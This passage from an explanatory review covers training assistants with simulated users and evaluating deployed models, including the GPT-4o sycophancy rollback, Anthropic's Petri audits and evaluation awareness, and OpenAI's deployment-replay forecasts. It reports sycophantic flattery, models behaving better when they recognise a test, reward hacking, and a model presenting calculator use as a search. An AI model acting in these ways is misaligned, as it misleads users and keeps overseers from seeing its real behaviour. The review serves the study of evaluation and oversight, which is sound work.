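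In the final test, nine other language models played the user in eight task environments. The agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 and the one trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1. The MIMESIS agent did better with all nine, but these results are not independent, because five of the simulated users were general-purpose assistants, which may all be too cooperative in similar ways. Still, Suh and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar simulators put the same assistant first as people did, so this kind of test is some evidence about which of two agents is better.

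Phan and colleagues raised the average to 31.1 by adding a coach, a model that reads the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, then writes a note on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent reads the note and recalculates the probability of each token in the original reply. Training then reinforces each token with weight

$$g = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_{\text{with note}}}{p_{\text{without note}}}\right)$$

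where $\beta$ sets how strongly the note counts. With $\beta = 1$, a token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a weight of 0.67, and one whose probability falls to 0.1 gets 0.33. After training, the agent works without notes. Coaching also makes the agent depend more on the simulator, because it now learns from private thoughts that no real customer had.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), Naous, Boutilier and colleagues had the simulated user also provide the reward. Before each message, the simulator writes a hidden assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5, and training raises the average rating. Training took 55% less computation than it did with a separate LLM judge.

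In the final test, Gemini 3.1 Pro graded responses against WildBench's checklists. A 1.5-billion-parameter assistant satisfied 28.8% of the checklist items before training and 39.8% to 41.4% afterwards, depending on the simulator and the source of the reward. Gemini had also generated the hidden assessments that the simulator learned from, so the reward and the final test may share biases.

Naous and colleagues used human ratings only to check the simulator's own ratings, and did not have people rate the trained assistants. On SimulatorArena's 909 conversations, the simulator's ratings correlated with people's at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes.

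In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a recommendation policy on choices real people had already made. They first trained a model on records from a Chinese short-video platform to predict whether a user would like, share or dislike a video and what they would write about it. They then froze this model and used it to train the policy, which recommends books, films and local businesses. The policy proposes eight items for the same user history, the frozen model predicts a star rating for each, and training favours the items with above-average ratings.

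In the test, the policy had to pick a user's preferred item from a list. The table compares this policy with one of the same size that imitated reasoning written by the frozen model.

| Items | Trained on predicted ratings | Trained by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 41.9% | 39.5% |
| Films | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Local businesses | 38.0% | 34.6% |

The frozen model predicted the exact star rating of only 34% of films, but its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.70, and an error shared by all eight items does no harm.

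Past choices don't show how people would respond to the policy's own recommendations. A further test of ten recommendations in a row used the frozen model to simulate the user, so the result shows only how well the policy performs with the model that it was trained with. Li and colleagues say they ran no tests with live users.

### Does a more realistic simulator train a better assistant?

Four of the studies trained with both a more realistic and a less realistic simulator. In AlpacaFarm, the noisy annotators count as more realistic because they are closer to people in how inconsistent they are.

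| Less realistic | More realistic | Final judge | Result, less → more realistic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | Fine-tuned on real messages | People | 42.7% → 57.3% of choices | Suh and colleagues |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | Noisy annotators | People | 50% → 43% preferred to Davinci003 | Dubois and colleagues |
| Role-playing model | Fine-tuned on real messages | Checklist, three models | 53.6% → 61.5% of items | Suh and colleagues |
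| Prompted model | Trained, with hidden assessments | Checklist, one model | 39.8% → 41.1% of items | Naous and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | MIMESIS | Nine simulated users | 26.1 → 29.5 average score | Phan and colleagues |

The two studies with human judges got opposite results, probably because they made different parts of the simulation more realistic. Suh and colleagues made the dynamics more realistic and kept the same LLM judges for the reward. Real customers leave things out and change their minds, and an agent has to practise dealing with that. Dubois and colleagues made the reward more realistic by adding people's inconsistency, but a policy can't learn what people want from that inconsistency. The airline should therefore want simulated customers as unpredictable as real ones, but ratings with less random error than one real person's, as long as the ratings still reflect real disagreements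 between customers.

The benefit of simulating users more realistically also seems to vary. In Naous and colleagues' study, the trained simulator predicted real users' messages far better than the prompted one (perplexity of 3.7 versus 17.5). But when the same separate judge supplied the reward, the assistant trained with the better simulator scored only 1.3 points higher on the checklist than the one trained with the prompted simulator.

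One reason may be that all their training conversations began with a real user's message. When Suh and colleagues gave their role-playing simulator real opening messages, the assistant's checklist score rose from 53.6% to 56.6%. Adding random personas, such as an impatient user, raised it to 57.7%, and using the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 61.5%. They didn't test the two intermediate versions with people.

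A more capable simulator model does not replace human data. A newer 32-billion-parameter model playing the user produced no significant improvement over the 14-billion-parameter one. With fine-tuned simulators, however, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's checklist score from 60.7% to 64.8%.

Some of these gains could come from variety rather than realism. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller benefited when they deliberately made its environment model less predictable, and fine-tuned simulators are also less predictable than role-playing ones. The small gain from random personas is some evidence against this explanation, but a role-playing model told to be impatient may still behave much like one that isn't. To separate the two effects, researchers could train one assistant with a fine-tuned simulator and another with an equally varied but unrealistic one, then have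 people compare the assistants. Suh and colleagues' study suggests that about 90 participants, each making five choices, would be enough to measure the preference to within about 4 percentage points.

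## What deployed systems have shown

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

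### The GPT-4o rollback

ChatGPT's models learn from several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The answers scored during training are new and no user has seen them, so a model presumably predicted which button users would click, although OpenAI doesn't describe this step. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data.

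OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but changes that are harmless individually can do damage together. Suppose the original reward scores an honest answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and two changes each shift the difference by 0.25 towards the flattering answer. The honest answer still scores 0.15 higher with either change alone, but the flattering answer scores 0.10 higher with both. A preference for agreeable answers is a bias, not random noise, so collecting more clicks would not have corrected it.

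Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which score answers to fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, so other signals could easily outweigh a vague feeling. OpenAI decided to launch because users had responded well.

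The live trial compared the new version with the old one as a control, but it measured the wrong outcome. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the model had just been trained to improve, so the trial partly repeated the training signal instead of checking it. The reward may have predicted users' clicks correctly, but those clicks were a poor measure of whether the answers were good for users.

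OpenAI knows from its own records that it added the reward, had no launch test for sycophancy, and went ahead despite the testers' doubts. It calls its explanation of the cause an "early assessment." It believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback probably amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory had a broad effect.

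Restoring the old version removed all three changes at once, so the rollback couldn't show which of them mattered. OpenAI could have tested this by training a version with each of the eight possible combinations of the changes and measuring its sycophancy, but neither account reports such an experiment. The accounts also describe the feedback differently. In the first, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and presents thumbs clicks as something it already used in training, but in the second it calls the reward based on them an addition. Both may be true if the clicks entered training in a new way.

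This case shows that a model can pass offline tests and a live trial and still be bad enough to withdraw, but not how often that happens. OpenAI counts five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024, but doesn't report how sycophantic the others were. Milder sycophancy might also go unreported, because people often like it.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when the live trial looks good. It also planned an optional early test phase for some releases and said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. It made these promises within about a week of the rollback, when there could not yet be evidence that they work.

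### A judge for live conversations

Anthropic uses a simulated evaluator to monitor conversations. After answering a user, Claude assesses whether the conversation involves potentially harmful activity, and the system flags suspicious cases for review. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Claude Fable 5's assessments caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged. For high-priority conversations, the figure was 94%, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

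These figures measure agreement between two automatic judges, so they don't account for harms that both miss. A low false-positive rate can also produce many false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the system flags 94% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 94 and wrongly flag 999, leaving a reviewer with more than ten false alarms for each real case.

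### Audits with simulated users

Developers also use simulated people before release. Anthropic has used Petri, a tool it launched in October 2025, in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An auditor model supplies the dynamics by playing the user in a given scenario and making up the results of any tools that the tested model calls. A judge model then supplies the reward by scoring the conversation for behaviours such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests.

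Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 scenarios with each of two auditors and had three judges score every conversation, for a total of 1,086 scores per tested model. Anthropic's in-house audit is larger, with 2,300 sessions per model, according to the unofficial digest *Automated Behavioral Audit*.

Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are largely arbitrary, because they depend on how many scenarios could provoke each behaviour. If the researchers added more scenarios that could provoke lying, a model's average deception score would probably rise even though the model hadn't changed. The scores can help compare models, but they don't predict how often a released model will deceive its users.

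Anthropic also classified one result as inconclusive partly because it came from simulated rather than human targets. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's caution is reasonable, but a reassuring score against simulated targets would deserve the same caution.

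### How often models recognise a test

A model that recognises an audit may behave better than it would with real users. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the system card, a report that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. An investigator model used tools that read the tested model's internal activity, and a judge scored the signs of test recognition from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that recognition seemed to shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

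Another measure is how often models say they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 makes such remarks significantly more often than earlier models, but with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

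Counts of such remarks are hard to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of them than Opus 4.6, according to the unofficial digest *Evaluation Awareness*, but Anthropic attributes this mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic's own audit showed more remarks than for recent models while Petri showed fewer, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8*, and Anthropic trusted its own audit.

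Recognition can make an audit understate misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of audit conversations overall, recognises 43% of them as tests, and behaves perfectly in those. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 57%, where the rate is 1/0.57 = 1.75%. If the model would have misbehaved equally often in the recognised conversations, 1.75% is also the rate without recognition. But extreme scenarios are easier to recognise and may also be more tempting. If an unsuspecting model would misbehave in 5% of them, the overall rate without recognition would be

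$$0.43 \times 5\% + 0.57 \times 1.75\% \approx 3.15\%$$

The audit result is 1% in both cases. cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives almost no estimate of how much recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Anthropic tested the effect in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. According to a passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects on other tests. Comparing a model with itself gives better evidence than comparing different models, although the suppression may also have disturbed other parts of the model's reasoning.

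### Making the audits more realistic

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and triggers a rewrite if the message looks implausible. Researchers also rewrote the scenarios with more background detail. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced remarks about being tested by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced them by 37.2% and the new scenarios alone by 21.7%.

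Greater realism can also change what an audit measures. In the more realistic audits, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave now came later, among mundane details, and some models missed them. A lower score didn't necessarily mean better behaviour.

Some signs of a test are part of the scenario itself. A conversation that gives a model unusual authority and sensitive information may look suspicious, but removing those elements would remove the temptation that the audit is meant to study. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that individual user messages became more realistic, but whole audits were no harder to tell from real use. The paper attributes this to the harmful scenarios and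 the unnatural course of the conversations.

Real material from deployments helped more. In another project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, researchers gave the auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), tool definitions and codebases. The average realism win rate, which measures how often an audit passes for real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits of reward hacking. The measured rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly.

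### A forecast checked against live use

Developers can reuse messages from real people instead of inventing users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations with an existing ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. A GPT-5 grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations so that they could compare the forecast rates of misbehaviour with the actual ones.

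The replayed conversations were hard to distinguish from real ones. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from each traditional test.

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others. With GPT-5.2, for example, the grader found disallowed sexual content in 88.7 of every 100,000 replies and extremism in 0.8. Repeating the previous model's rates would predict much of that difference.

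For GPT-5.4, the replay method beat this simple forecast in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

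Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because the new model may request information that the old one never looked up. The researchers therefore had a language model simulate the tools in internal coding sessions. Another model compared real and simulated sessions and mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services. An airline could likewise give a simulator a copy of its booking database so that the simulator doesn't have to invent customer records.

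This study compares simulated and live outcomes on the same product, but it doesn't test a simulated user. Each replay ends after one reply, so it can't show how people adapt to a new model over several weeks. OpenAI says it had not fully considered this adaptation before the GPT-4o update. The same model also graded both sets of replies, so any misbehaviour it missed in both would not show up as a forecasting error. A million replayed conversations also have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

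### When developers report on themselves

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the method and revised the forecasts. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the comparison methods. Both errors had favoured the replay method. The table shows how the results changed. The "difficult prompts" are OpenAI's existing tests, which use messages that had led earlier models to misbehave.

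| Version of the analysis | Better than previous rates | Better than difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised forecasts, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The researchers published all three versions, so readers can see that the strongest result depended partly on an error. The researchers also say that the final comparison with difficult prompts should not count as confirmation, despite its p-value.

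OpenAI's public summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), is more favourable. It reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and better results than both comparison methods for the categories that changed most. The summary could leave readers too optimistic, even if every statement in it is true, because it omits that the method did not beat the previous rates overall and describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered without mentioning the revision.

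The published cases are also a biased sample. The GPT-4o failure was public, so OpenAI had to explain it, but outsiders may never hear about a similar problem that a company finds before release.

Outside researchers can do some checks with public conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour such as lying about tools was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, although the difference was not statistically significant.
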